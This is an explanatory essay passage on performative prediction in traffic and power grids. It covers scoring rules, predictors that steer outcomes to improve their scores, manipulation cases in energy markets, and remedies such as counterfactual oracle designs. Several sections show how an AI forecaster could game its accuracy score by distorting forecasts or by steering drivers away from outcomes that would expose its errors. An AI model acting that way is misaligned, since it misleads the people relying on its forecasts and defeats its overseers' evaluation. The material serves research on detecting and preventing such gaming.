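If other causes make delays vary with a standard deviation of 30 minutes, a 100-day experiment would measure this difference with a standard error of 6 minutes. The estimated slope would be about −0.8, with a standard error of 0.3. That is enough to show that drivers respond, but not to tell whether the slope is steeper than −1, where repeated retraining stops converging. Changing the forecast by 20 minutes instead of 10 would halve the slope's standard error, but would make the forecasts less useful to drivers, who might stop believing them.

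Forecasters have other reasons to avoid changing their forecasts at random. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues mention harm to users and the commercial value of accurate predictions. A lender that did this would have to assign interest rates at random, which regulators don't allow.

Randomising an app's drivers gives a far larger sample than randomising days, but it can hide an effect that all the drivers share. Suppose half the drivers see a forecast of 110 minutes and half see 90. The average forecast is 100, so everyone on the road is delayed by 100 minutes, and comparing the two groups' delays suggests that the forecast has no effect. But if all the drivers had seen 110, the delay would have been 92. The experiment shows how many people in each group stayed at home, but calculating the delay from that requires a model of the road. Similarly, sending a price forecast to 1,000 households can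 show how they respond, but not what would happen to the price if a million households did the same.

A switchback design, like the one in Google's ten-city experiment, avoids this by changing the forecast for everybody from day to day. But each day then counts as roughly one observation, however many people take part.

Responses that carry over from one day to the next distort comparisons between days. Suppose drivers make 40% of their remaining adjustment to a new forecasting rule each day. If two rules alternate daily, drivers never fully adjust to either, and the measured difference is only a quarter of the lasting one. If the rules alternate weekly, the last day of each week would show about 95% of the lasting difference, but a year has only 52 weekly blocks. On a grid, the effect can also be overstated. A factory that postpones work after a peak alert raises demand the next day, and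 if that is a comparison day, the alert seems to have reduced demand by more than it did.

Some questions would take too long to answer this way. An operator could alternate days with and without peak alerts and soon learn how much load switches off in response. But Texas has had only four coincident peaks a year, so learning how often alerts move the peak to another interval would take many years.

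### Fitting a response and choosing the best forecast

Once an operator has tried a range of forecasts, it can use the results to look for a better one. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, study a method with three steps:

1. The operator uses a range of different models and records the data that follow each of them.
2. It fits a fairly simple formula for the response to these records.
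3. It calculates which model would perform best if the formula were right. This step needs no new data.

The formula will be wrong to some degree, so Lin and Zrnic ask how much this costs. They prove that the chosen model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

2 × (misspecification error + statistical error)

The misspecification error is the largest gap, across all available models, between the true loss and the loss the formula would give with unlimited data, so more data can't reduce it. The statistical error comes from the limited number of records, n, and for many problems it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

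Methods that assume no formula avoid the misspecification error but need much more data. For one of them, the upper bound on the extra loss shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/(d+1)), where n is the number of samples and d is the number of parameters in the model. With nine parameters, halving that bound takes about 1,000 times as much data, compared with four times as much to halve the statistical error of the plug-in method.

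In one of Lin and Zrnic's examples, a coin comes up heads with probability 0.5 + μθ + ηθ² after a forecast of θ. The operator wrongly assumes a straight line, 0.5 + βθ, and tries forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1. With enough data, the fitted slope approaches μ + 0.75η. If μ and η are both 0.1, the slope is 0.175 and the best forecast under the fitted line is 0.635. The true best forecast is 0.634, so the wrong formula does almost no harm in this case.

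The general guarantee is much weaker. If the formula is exactly right for 95% of people but doesn't describe how the other 5% behave, the guarantee for a probability forecast allows an extra squared error of up to 0.2, even with unlimited data. Guessing 50% every time gives a squared error of only 0.25. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a more cautious approach, in which the operator considers many response functions close to the fitted one and chooses the model that does best in the worst case.

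Tests of such methods on electricity often use simulated customers. In *Learning and Optimization for Price-based Demand Response of Electric Vehicle Charging* by Gu, Pan and colleagues (2024), a neural network predicts how much energy drivers will request at each price. The researchers trained the network to reduce the charging station's operating costs instead of forecasting errors, and costs fell by more than 20% compared with the usual two-step method. But the researchers wrote the formulas that generated the drivers' responses, so the test shows only that the network could learn those responses.

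### Anticipating a delayed response

People often need time to react to a forecast, so in *Performative Time-Series Forecasting*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) first predict the reaction and then use it to predict the outcome. For traffic in Los Angeles, they treat the traffic at neighbouring sensors as the reaction. They estimate the delay for each neighbour by finding the time shift that best aligns its readings with those at the target sensor. One neural network then predicts each neighbour's readings that far ahead, and another model uses these predictions to forecast traffic at the target sensor.

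This approach reduced the average error by 12.8% for traffic up to two hours ahead, compared with the same forecasting models trained in the usual way. For weekly Covid-19 deaths, with people's mobility as the reaction, it reduced the average error by 37.1%.

These improvements are useful, but they don't show that any forecast changed traffic. The method's inputs don't include the forecasts that drivers saw, and the best-matching delay between two sensors may just be the time cars take to drive from one to the other. The method could improve forecasts just as much on a road where no driver had seen a forecast.

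### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how far a firm's predictions can move the people who use them. A firm's performative power is

P = max over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

- u is a person, and z(u) is that person's data under the firm's current system, such as the length of a trip.
- f is a change that the firm could make, and z_f(u) is what the person's data would be after it.
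- dist measures the difference between the two.

Suppose the service on the first road publishes a forecast of 100 minutes and could publish anything from 50 to 150. It can change everybody's delay by up to 40 minutes, so its performative power is 40 minutes. An experiment that raised the forecast by 10 minutes would change the delay by 8 minutes, which shows that the power is at least 8 minutes. Any single experiment gives such a lower limit without a model of the whole market.

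The measure reflects the size of each change but not its direction. A service that could make half its users' trips 10 minutes shorter and the other half 10 minutes longer would have a power of 10 minutes, even though the average trip time would stay the same.

In a simple market model, Hardt and colleagues find that a firm's power to influence users decreases when users have alternatives and falls to zero when two firms offer perfect substitutes. This result could be misleading for traffic, because two identical apps could together send most of a city's drivers down the same road even if neither could redirect them by changing its predictions alone.

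Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) estimated the performative power of online search in *An engine not a camera*. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results and analysed tens of thousands of clicks. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that consistently ranking the top result lower could change its traffic by as much as 66%.

They then imagine a website that gets 80% of its referrals from Google and is one of the top two results for 70% of those. They reduce the 66% effect measured in the experiment by a fifth to allow for time in second place. Google could then influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the site's traffic. The figures other than the 66% are assumptions.

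*An engine not a camera* could rearrange search results for individual users because one person's clicks hardly affect another's in the short term. It also didn't need the search company to change anything. The same method wouldn't work for a navigation app. An extension could change the travel times that a few drivers see, but their responses would be too few to change the traffic.

### What remains unmeasured on grids and roads

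Researchers have largely not measured how much real traffic and electricity use change when a published forecast changes. Google's experiment varied the ranking of routes and the battery and car trials varied tariffs, rather than forecasts. Estimates of the response to peak alerts depend on guesses about what demand would have been without the alerts. Most of the other evidence comes from simulations in which researchers chose the response, so it can't show how strong the real response is.

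Some of the missing data probably exist already. Navigation services and firms that sell peak alerts know what they told their users and when, but they seldom publish it. An archive of past forecasts, with the time and audience of each, would let outsiders compare cases just above and below a threshold, such as the cut-off for a peak alert. But where a forecast is a smooth function of the weather and the calendar, even a complete archive could not separate the forecast's effect from theirs, so the operator would still have to vary some forecasts on purpose.

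## When a predictor gains by steering the outcome

A predictor that knows how people respond to its forecasts can look for the forecast that will come true or the one that will get the best score, which may be different.

A proper scoring rule is a way to score probability forecasts under which honesty is best if the forecast can't affect the outcome. The best known is the quadratic rule, also called the Brier rule after Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the loss after a forecast of p is (p − y)². A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain loses 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry. If the true probability is q, the expected loss is

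q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is the error in the forecast. The second is the variance of the outcome, which is highest when q is 50% and zero when the event is certain to happen or certain not to. A weather forecast doesn't change the chance of rain, so the forecaster can reduce only the first term, by reporting q.

Most research on scoring rules assumes that the forecast does not influence the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point to a 1956 paper by McCarthy that explicitly assumed neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. If the forecast does influence it, the error and the variance both depend on the forecast p, and the forecaster can gain by accepting some error to get a larger fall in the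 variance.

### Steering a delay

Forecasts of a quantity, such as a delay in minutes, don't always create this incentive. Suppose the outcome is y = a + bp plus random noise with variance σ². The expected squared error is then

(a + bp − p)² + σ²

The forecast can't change σ², so the predictor does best by making the first term zero, which happens at the fixed point. The predictor gains nothing by steering the outcome, however strongly drivers respond.

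This changes if some delays are harder to predict than others. Suppose the standard deviation of the delay is always 30% of its average, because small accidents cause longer delays on a crowded road. The table compares the holiday road from the earlier sections with the self-fulfilling road that has the same fixed point.

| Average delay after forecast p | Correct forecast | Best-scoring forecast | Average delay that follows | Mean squared error, correct and best-scoring |
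|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 − 0.8p | 100 | 102 | 98 | 900 and 884 |
| 20 + 0.8p | 100 | 26 | 41 | 900 and 369 |

On both roads, the predictor gains by shortening the delay, since short delays are easier to predict. On the holiday road, it has to exaggerate the delay to shorten it. Each minute added to the forecast cuts the delay by 0.8 minutes but widens the gap between forecast and delay by 1.8, so the best exaggeration is only about 2 minutes. On the self-fulfilling road, each minute taken off the forecast also cuts the delay by 0.8 minutes, but widens the gap by only 0.2. A forecast that is 15 minutes too low on average scores far better there than the correct one.

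Drivers benefit from both false forecasts, but only because of the assumption about noise. If a completely jammed road were more predictable than a half-full one, the predictor could gain by making the jam worse.

### Steering a probability

With a yes-or-no event, the variance always depends on the probability, so a forecast that moves the probability also changes how predictable the event is. Suppose the event has probability f(p) = c + αp after a forecast of p. Putting this in place of q gives an expected loss of

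(1 − 2α)p² + (α − 2c)p + c

If α is below ½, this curve opens upward with its lowest point at p = (2c − α)/(2(1 − 2α)), and the predictor reports that value, or the nearest possible one if it lies outside 0 to 1. If α is above ½, the curve opens downward, so the loss is lowest at one end and the predictor reports either 0% or 100%.

The table gives three invented cases.

| Event | Response | Correct forecast | Best-scoring forecast | Probability that follows | Loss, correct and best-scoring |
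|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer overload | 0.2 + 0.3p | 28.6% | 12.5% | 23.75% | 0.204 and 0.194 |
| Fuel shortage | 0.1 + 0.6p | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0.1875 and 0.10 |
| Holiday jam | 1 − 0.25p | 80% | 75% | 81.25% | 0.160 and 0.156 |

In the first case, a utility forecasts the chance that a neighbourhood's transformer will be overloaded before a storm. Households that hear the warning charge their cars and batteries in case the power fails, which adds to the load. In the second case, a motoring service forecasts the chance that filling stations will run out of fuel on a holiday weekend, and worried drivers fill up early. The service scores best by forecasting zero risk, although one weekend in ten will then have a shortage.

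The utility and the motoring service both reduce a danger by understating it, so their customers might not mind. But a higher baseline risk reverses the incentive, as with the bank's borrowers earlier. If the baseline risk of a shortage were 30% instead of 10%, the motoring service would score best by announcing that a shortage was certain, and it would be right nine times out of ten.

In the third case, a jam is certain unless drivers are warned, and warnings keep some of them at home. The predictor gains by warning them slightly too little, because more of them then set out and the jam becomes more certain.

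The gap between the best-scoring forecast and the correct one, p*, is α(p* − ½)/(1 − 2α), unless the best-scoring forecast is capped at 0 or 1. With a slope α of 0.25, the gap is half the distance between the correct forecast and 50%, and with a slope of −0.25, it is a sixth of that distance. Most responses to forecasts on grids and roads are self-defeating, so if they are also smooth, forecasters scored on accuracy have only a weak reason to steer the outcome.

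Predictors can have a stronger incentive to steer the outcome when it jumps in response to the forecast. In the earlier example of two hours competing to be the coincident peak, the peak jumped from hour A to hour B when the published probability for A passed 80%. Under the quadratic rule, the best forecast is just under 80%. Hour A is then certain to be the peak and the loss is about 0.04, whereas any forecast above 80% has a loss of at least 0.64. The best forecast also happens to divide the customers almost perfectly between the two hours, so in this case the operator would want the predictor to minimize its loss.

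### Why the correct forecast is almost never the best

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that the problem extends beyond the quadratic rule and straight-line responses. They consider an expert, human or AI, who knows the response function and reports whatever maximises the expected score, while the person paying for the forecasts doesn't know it. In this setting, an honest report is a fixed point of the response function.

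*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier post by some of the same researchers, explains the incentive by comparing it to betting. A trader who believes an event has a 60% chance of happening buys securities that pay $1 if it does, at every price up to 60 cents. If buying a few more at 61 cents made the event more likely, it could be worth taking a small loss on them, because the ones already bought would gain value.

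The quadratic rule creates the same kind of stake. A forecaster who has said 80% loses 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so she is better off by 0.6 if it happens. In general, the stake for a forecast of p is 2p − 1, which is positive above 50%, negative below it and zero at 50%.

At the fixed point, the error term is at its minimum, so a tiny change in the forecast adds almost nothing to it. But the same change shifts the probability of the event by α per unit, and the forecaster gains from that shift in proportion to her stake. She therefore gains by moving slightly away from the fixed point unless, by coincidence, her stake is zero or the response is flat there. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a smooth response function drawn at random from a broad class, the probability that a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and the best-scoring report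 is zero.

The theorem doesn't say that the forecast will be far off. For that, the paper proves a limit on the error of the best-scoring report:

error ≤ sensitivity × stake / curvature

Sensitivity is the steepest slope of the response function, and curvature measures how severely the rule penalizes a misreport. For the quadratic rule with two outcomes, the limit is the sensitivity times the distance between the report and 50%. In the transformer example, the limit is 0.3 × 37.5, or 11.25 percentage points, which equals the gap between the report of 12.5% and the resulting probability of 23.75%.

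The researchers also calculated the largest possible error for each upward slope. Under the quadratic rule, it grows with the slope to 25 percentage points at a slope of ½. It then falls, because the best reports stay at 0% or 100% and the event's probability gets closer to them as the slope increases. The logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, allows much smaller errors. According to the earlier post, they reach about 5 points at a slope of ¼, compared with 12.5 under the quadratic rule. Forecasters using the logarithmic rule can't safely report 0%, because their loss is infinite if the event happens.

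A predictor can steer the outcome a long way and still make only a small error. In one of the paper's constructions, the event has a probability of 2.4% after a forecast of 0%. The probability rises with the forecast at a slope of 0.97 until it reaches 80%, and stays there for all higher forecasts. The only fixed point is 80%. A predictor that reports 0% is wrong by just 2.4 percentage points, and its loss is 0.024, compared with 0.16 at the fixed point. Anyone who checked its forecasts against outcomes would find them excellent, even though reporting 0% instead of 80% had lowered the probability of the event by almost 78 points.

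### Two outcomes and three

Given this limit, one way to reduce the error is to choose a scoring rule with high curvature relative to the stake. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for events with two outcomes, this can make the error arbitrarily small. They use an exponential rule, in which the expected score of an honest forecast grows in proportion to eᴷᵖ. The ratio of stake to curvature is then 1/K for every forecast, so the error is at most the sensitivity divided by K. With a sensitivity of 0.5, K = 50 keeps the error to at most one percentage point.

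However, the rule gives little incentive for accuracy on some forecasts. With K = 50, a small misreport is penalized about 4,200 times as heavily when the true probability is 67% as when it is 50%. The researchers note that nobody would pay a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half, and that a model trained on such a rule might learn little about events with probabilities near 50%. They prove that every rule with equally small errors has this defect, because the variation in penalties must grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

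For three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. With two outcomes, the forecaster can only raise or lower a single number. A misreport therefore changes the same number that determines the forecaster's stake, and the designer can attach a large penalty to it. With three, the forecaster can also switch between reports that would earn the same score if each were honest. Suppose a service publishes the chances that the peak will fall in hours A, B and C. It might overstate the chance of B and understate that of C, which would lower its score only slightly, and gain because customers reacted in a way that made A more certain.

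The proof constructs such a response for any given rule. For weak responses, the unavoidable error in the construction is only about 1.3% of the sensitivity, so the theorem rules out perfect accuracy more clearly than it rules out decent accuracy. The true minimum error could be higher.

Simulations give some idea of typical errors under the quadratic rule. Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random straight-line responses for events with five outcomes and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them within a time limit. They measured error as the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the five probabilities. The average error was 0.10, about the same as overstating one probability by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. A quarter of the errors were above 0.138. Error correlated more strongly with how uneven the correct forecast was (0.41) than with how sensitive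 the response was (0.31).

These averages describe random matrices, not people, whose response could be much weaker.

### Several forecasts that would come true

When several forecasts would come true, a scoring rule can reward some of them more than others. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run after forecast p is

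f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast of 60% has an expected loss of 0.24, while honest forecasts of 10% and 90% each have an expected loss of 0.09. Under any strictly proper rule, at least one of the outer forecasts scores higher than the middle one, because the expected score of an honest forecast is a convex function of the forecast probability.

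But the predictor can score better than it would with any of the three. If it reports that a run is certain, the run happens with probability 94.6% and the expected loss is 0.054. Among low forecasts, the best is about 3%, with an expected loss of 0.078. A forecast chosen only to minimize expected loss would therefore announce the run, even though an honest forecast of 10% was available and would have left the bank fairly safe.

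The formula is invented, and the honest forecasts tie because the quadratic rule is symmetric. Other proper rules break the tie: the earlier post constructs one that always rewards the fixed point where the event is most likely, and another that rewards the fixed point where it is least likely. Whoever chooses the rule therefore also chooses, perhaps without noticing, which outcome the forecaster would prefer.

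### Warnings about a road that nobody then takes

A predictor can also steer people away from outcomes that are hard to predict. Boeken and colleagues describe a highway, Route A, where traffic jams are difficult to forecast. The forecaster falsely predicts a severe jam there, so all the cars take Route B, which is easier to forecast. The forecast for Route B is right, and nobody tests the one for Route A.

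Their numerical example, adapted from Othman and Sandholm, applies to this case. Suppose Route A has a 50% chance of being clear and Route B has a 25% chance, and drivers take whichever route the forecaster says is more likely to be clear. After an honest forecast, they take Route A, and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives Route A a 20% chance, they take Route B, and the expected loss falls to 0.1875. The forecaster's record is then flawless, even though drivers are half as likely to find a clear road.

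In this example, the forecasts affect which route people choose but not the chance that either route will be clear. Boeken and colleagues prove that even under this restriction, no ordinary scoring rule makes honest forecasting the best strategy for every way people might choose, except rules that give the same score whatever happens.

On a real highway, the trick would be hard to keep up, because some drivers ignore the forecast and road sensors would show that Route A was clear. It would work better where nobody can observe what the alternative would have led to. For example, if a forecast of low demand persuades a utility not to build a power line, nobody will learn how much electricity its customers would have used with the line.

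### Drift, reversion and audits

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, compares two kinds of response and adds the possibility of an audit. Let r be the probability that the event would have had if the forecast had no influence. In the drift model, the forecast pulls the probability toward itself:

f(p) = αp + (1 − α)r

The transformer and fuel examples are of this type. In the reversion model, a confident forecast pulls the probability toward 50%:

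f(p) = ψ/2 + (1 − ψ)r, where ψ = (2p − 1)²

Chan's example is an election in which supporters of the expected winner stay home. Holiday traffic may behave similarly. If a forecaster says a jam is almost certain, some drivers cancel their trips, and if she says the road will almost certainly be clear, others take it.

Under drift, a forecaster scored by a proper rule exaggerates, reporting too high a probability above 50% and too low a one below it. Under reversion, she reports a forecast less confident than r. This is not necessarily dishonest, because in the reversion model r itself is usually the wrong forecast. If r is 90% and she reports 90%, the event has a probability of only 64%. A forecast of about 78% would match the resulting probability, but the quadratic rule gives the best score to a forecast of about 70%, which leads to a probability of 83%. Of the 20 points between r and that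 report, 12 correct for people's reaction to the forecast and 8 steer the outcome to improve the score. Chan treats any departure from r as manipulation, which is too strict in this case.

The audit in Chan's model is more likely to catch a forecaster the further her report is from r. Suppose that the expected fine is (k/2)(p − r)². Under drift and the quadratic rule, the best report is then

r + α(2r − 1)/(k + 2 − 4α)

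as long as the denominator is positive and the result lies between 0 and 1. In the transformer example, a fine with k = 2 raises the best report from 12.5% to 24%, much closer to the correct 28.6%. A larger fine brings it closer still, but Chan proves that no finite fine closes the gap under a strictly proper rule, unless r is 0, 50% or 100%. The reason is the same as before: close to the honest report, the fine for a tiny misreport is negligible and the gain from steering isn't.

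The model also assumes that the auditor can tell how far the report is from r. An auditor who knew r precisely wouldn't need the forecaster, and one with only a rough idea of r could catch only large misreports.

### Which forecasters would find the gain

These results describe a predictor that accounts for its own influence, which most forecasting software doesn't do. If repeated retraining settles, it leads to a stable model rather than an optimal one. For a probability forecast that can take any value, the stable model's forecast is a fixed point.

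An organisation can select for steering without intending to. Suppose a utility tries several forecasting models in live use and keeps the one with the lowest error. Each model's error then depends partly on how its forecasts affect customers, so a model that makes the outcome more predictable has an advantage.

How soon this matters depends on the size of the gain. In the transformer example, the steering model's average loss is lower by about 0.01. Because losses vary randomly from day to day, a utility making one forecast a day would have to run each model for about 5,200 days before the expected difference was twice its standard error. In the fuel example, about 70 days would be enough. A navigation service that makes thousands of forecasts a day could detect even the smaller gain quickly, although correlation between forecasts for neighbouring roads would slow it down.

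No grid operator or navigation company is known to have distorted a forecast to improve its accuracy score. So far, the evidence for this incentive in energy and traffic comes only from mathematics and simulation.

### Forecasters who gain money

Forecasters in electricity markets often have a financial interest in the outcome, and they can profit from reporting a wrong forecast. Suppose a company expects its customers to use 1,000 megawatt-hours but reports only 900 in the day-ahead market, where the price is €80 per megawatt-hour. The shortage raises the real-time price to €100, so the missing 100 megawatt-hours cost the company an extra €2,000. But if it also sells 300 megawatt-hours from its own power plants in real time, it earns an extra €6,000 from those sales.

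Koumpis, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers*, argue that companies are steering the outcomes they predict for their own gain. In public data from three European countries, the volume sold in the day-ahead market was persistently below actual consumption. The gap was largest at night and in the evening and almost disappeared around midday. Random forecasting errors would put sales sometimes above consumption and sometimes below it, so the researchers attribute the gap to strategy.

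In their model, the gain from under-reporting for a buyer that owns no generation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of buyers, n, grows. If a buyer owns real-time generation, its gain stays above a minimum however large the market becomes, because that minimum depends on the buyer's own plants and on how steeply the cost of real-time generation rises.

The theory is convincing, but the data are weaker evidence. Companies also buy electricity through long-term contracts and after the day-ahead auction, so the auction volume can be below consumption even if everybody forecasts honestly. The researchers fit their model to the market data by assuming that the reports are strategic and looking for the plant ownership that would make those reports profitable, so the fit can't show that strategy caused the gap.

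Regulators have documented clearer cases. In Germany, each trader or supplier must match the electricity it feeds in and takes out to a schedule, and pays for balancing energy if it misses. SMARD, the German regulator's electricity data site, compares this charge to a penalty for departing from the schedule. The charge therefore rewards accuracy, but a company can also become accurate by steering the outcome in a way the grid needs, for example by running a battery to bring its customers' net demand back to the forecast.

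On three days in June 2019, balancing energy was cheaper than electricity on the exchange, which gave companies a reason to sell power they didn't have and pay for the shortfall, according to *Fines for manipulation of wholesale energy market* (2021) by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. Grid operators had to use all their balancing energy for long periods to keep the system stable. The Bundesnetzagentur (2020) had already found that some companies' generation forecasts included energy that was not available to them. Clean Energy Wire's *German grid agency fines traders electricity market manipulation* reports that the regulator later fined Energi Danmark €200,000 and Optimax Energy €175,000 for selling electricity they did not intend to buy or generate.

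Enron used false demand figures in California in 2000. Lawyers' memos quoted by Electricity Forum describe a strategy called "load shift", in which the company's traders overstated loads to make power lines appear congested. Enron then collected fees for sending its power another way. One memo put the profit at about $30 million for the year, but a later memo from another law firm said this was greatly exaggerated.

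In all these cases, the companies made money from the false figures themselves or from the shortages that followed. A better accuracy score would have been worth little to them, and a forecaster who cared only about accuracy would have had no reason to do what they did. Profit and accuracy can also conflict. Hypothetically, a company that publishes price forecasts and owns batteries could predict that electricity will be cheapest at three in the morning, so that other people's batteries charge then and its own can charge more cheaply at two. It would gain because the forecast was wrong. Similarly, a hypothetical navigation company that sold faster routes to paying customers could gain by sending everyone else down slower ones.

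Traffic forecasts for toll roads are a less certain case. Investors pay for a road if they expect enough drivers to use it, so an optimistic forecast can cause the road to be built. Maurice Blackburn, the law firm that represented investors in a class action over the forecasts for Brisbane's Clem7 tunnel, says the tunnel has carried less than 25% of the forecast traffic on average. The forecaster, AECOM Australia, and the tunnel's owner settled with the investors for A$121 million without admitting liability, according to Local Transport Today's *AECOM offers settlement to investors in Oz toll road flop* (2016). AECOM also paid the project's creditors A$280 million, according to InfraPPP World's *AECOM settles lawsuit over Australian toll road*. Global Construction Review's *Arup settles Australian lawsuit over “utterly absurd” traffic forecasts* reports that the engineering firm Arup settled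 a similar lawsuit over another Brisbane toll road, Airport Link, after its former lead forecaster criticised the traffic models in court.

The settlements don't establish that anybody inflated the forecasts on purpose. If several honest forecasters make errors in both directions and investors choose the projects with the highest forecasts, the roads that get built will tend to carry less traffic than predicted. Roads whose forecasts were too low are never built, so nobody observes those errors.

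## Scoring and training rules that remove the gain from steering

Researchers have proposed several ways to train or score a predictor so that steering the outcome doesn't improve its score. These methods don't address forecasters who make money from false figures, as Enron did.

A day-ahead forecast of peak demand shows how the remedies differ. Suppose tomorrow's demand would peak at 88 gigawatts if nobody saw a forecast, and customers cut their use by 0.6 gigawatts for each gigawatt by which the published forecast exceeds 80. If the forecast is p, the peak is 88 − 0.6(p − 80), so only a forecast of 85 gigawatts comes true. As on the holiday road, a forecaster scored on accuracy would forecast slightly more than 85 if higher peaks were harder to predict.

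### Treating the outcome as given

One remedy is to train the predictor as if its forecasts had no effect. Under the quadratic rule, a small increase in a probability forecast p changes the expected loss at the rate

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p)

The first part comes from the forecast's error and is zero at a fixed point. The second comes from the forecast's influence on the event, where f′ is the slope of the response. In the transformer example, with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.3p, the whole expression is zero at 12.5%, the best-scoring forecast, while the first part alone is zero at 28.6%, the correct forecast. Programmers can remove the second part with an instruction called a stop-gradient, which makes the software treat the outcome as a constant.

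Oesterheld and colleagues point out that ordinary training on observed outcomes already leaves out how a different forecast would have changed the outcome. The software just moves each forecast toward the outcome that followed it. If the training converges, it ends at a fixed point. In the peak example, the response has a slope of −0.6, which is weak enough for repeated retraining to settle at 85.

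A stop-gradient no longer protects against steering if developers select forecasts by the scores they lead to. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different forecasts and repeats those that score well, can find the steering forecast without being told how people respond. An automated search over training settings can have the same effect if it keeps the settings with the best total score, even when every model in the search uses a stop-gradient.

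Similarly, whether no-regret learning rewards steering depends on how regret is measured. Oesterheld and colleagues measure it as how much better other forecasts would have scored on the outcomes that actually occurred. They prove that, if the response is continuous over the forecasts in use, average regret shrinks to zero if and only if average forecasting error does. If regret instead compares each forecast with the outcomes that other forecasts would have caused, learning leads to the best-scoring forecast and the incentive to steer returns.

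Prediction markets can also weaken the incentive to steer. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, each trader submits a forecast and receives a score for it, and people respond to the average forecast, weighted by each trader's share of the money. A trader's error is at most their share of the money times the error limit for a lone forecaster. In the transformer example, a single trader forecasts 12.5%. The average forecast is 22.7% with two equal traders, 27.6% with ten, and 28.5% with a hundred. The average could still be poor in a market with one dominant trader, even if the small traders were accurate.

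None of these methods selects among several fixed points. In the earlier bank-run example, the forecasts that would come true were 10%, 60% and 90%. Repeated retraining settles at 10% if it starts at 59%, but at 90% if it starts at 61%. Oesterheld and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the predictor isn't choosing the outcome to serve its own goal. But depositors still get the worse outcome if the first forecast happens to be 61%. The method is safest when there is only one fixed point and its outcome is acceptable, as in the peak example.

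### Scoring only forecasts that nobody saw

Another remedy is to score a forecast only if nobody could have reacted to it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for an oracle, an AI system that does nothing but answer questions. Before anybody reads an answer, a random draw decides whether to hide it. If the draw hides the answer, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the oracle. Otherwise, the oracle receives a score of zero and its task ends, and only then do people see the answer. The reward is

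R = I × S(F, o)

A proper scoring rule S compares the oracle's answer o with the quantity in question, F. The oracle receives this score if its answer stays hidden (I = 1) and zero if people read it (I = 0). Because hidden answers influence nobody, the oracle does best by reporting the average outcome that would follow if nobody read its answer.

In the peak example, the oracle reports 88 gigawatts, which is correct if the operator publishes no forecast. If the operator publishes that figure, customers respond and the peak is only 83.2 gigawatts, so 88 is too high for scheduling power stations. It is still the right figure for deciding whether the grid needs an alert.

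Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the difference with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changes a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network was trained only on hidden predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. A published prediction of 10.5 would have come true for that company, but more training on hidden predictions would never have led the network to it.

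Hidden days would also give grid operators a measurement of demand without an alert, which they lack. National Grid had to guess this demand from similar days. But an operator that hid 5% of its forecasts at random would have only about six hidden days between June and September. One of them might be the hottest day of the year, and in the example the peak would then be 88 gigawatts instead of 85. The operator could exempt extreme days from the random selection, but then it would never score the forecasts it most needs to be accurate.

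The method also requires that people see no other forecast of the same outcome on the hidden days. If an operator hides one system's forecast and then publishes another's, the first system would have to predict how people react to the published one. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against asking the same question again after a forecast is hidden. On a grid with several private alert services, all of them would have to withhold their alerts on the same days. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues more broadly that the safety of such designs depends partly on how multiple oracles interact.

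*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant that hides the forecast only inside the model the system uses for planning, so the operator never has to withhold a real forecast. But that model must describe how customers behave without a forecast, and an operator who publishes one every day has no data to check the model against.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest limiting an oracle to a short list of safe answers, but this doesn't remove the incentive to steer. A service that can only rate tomorrow's peak demand green, orange or red might still choose red because the warning makes demand easier to predict.

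### Forecasts for each possible action

An operator can also ask for a separate forecast for each action it might take, such as doing nothing, sending an alert or paying factories to shut down. If the forecasts affect demand only through the operator's choice of action, they can't affect demand once the operator has chosen. Boeken and colleagues show that a forecast conditioned on the action has a correct value that doesn't depend on what the forecaster reports.

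For this to work, the operator must keep the forecasts private, or customers could react to them as well as to the action. It must also describe each action in detail. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of a professor who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish. A professor who sees a forecast that they won't enjoy the meal at one restaurant may order something cheap there and make the forecast come true. An operator should likewise specify which customers would receive an alert and for which hour.

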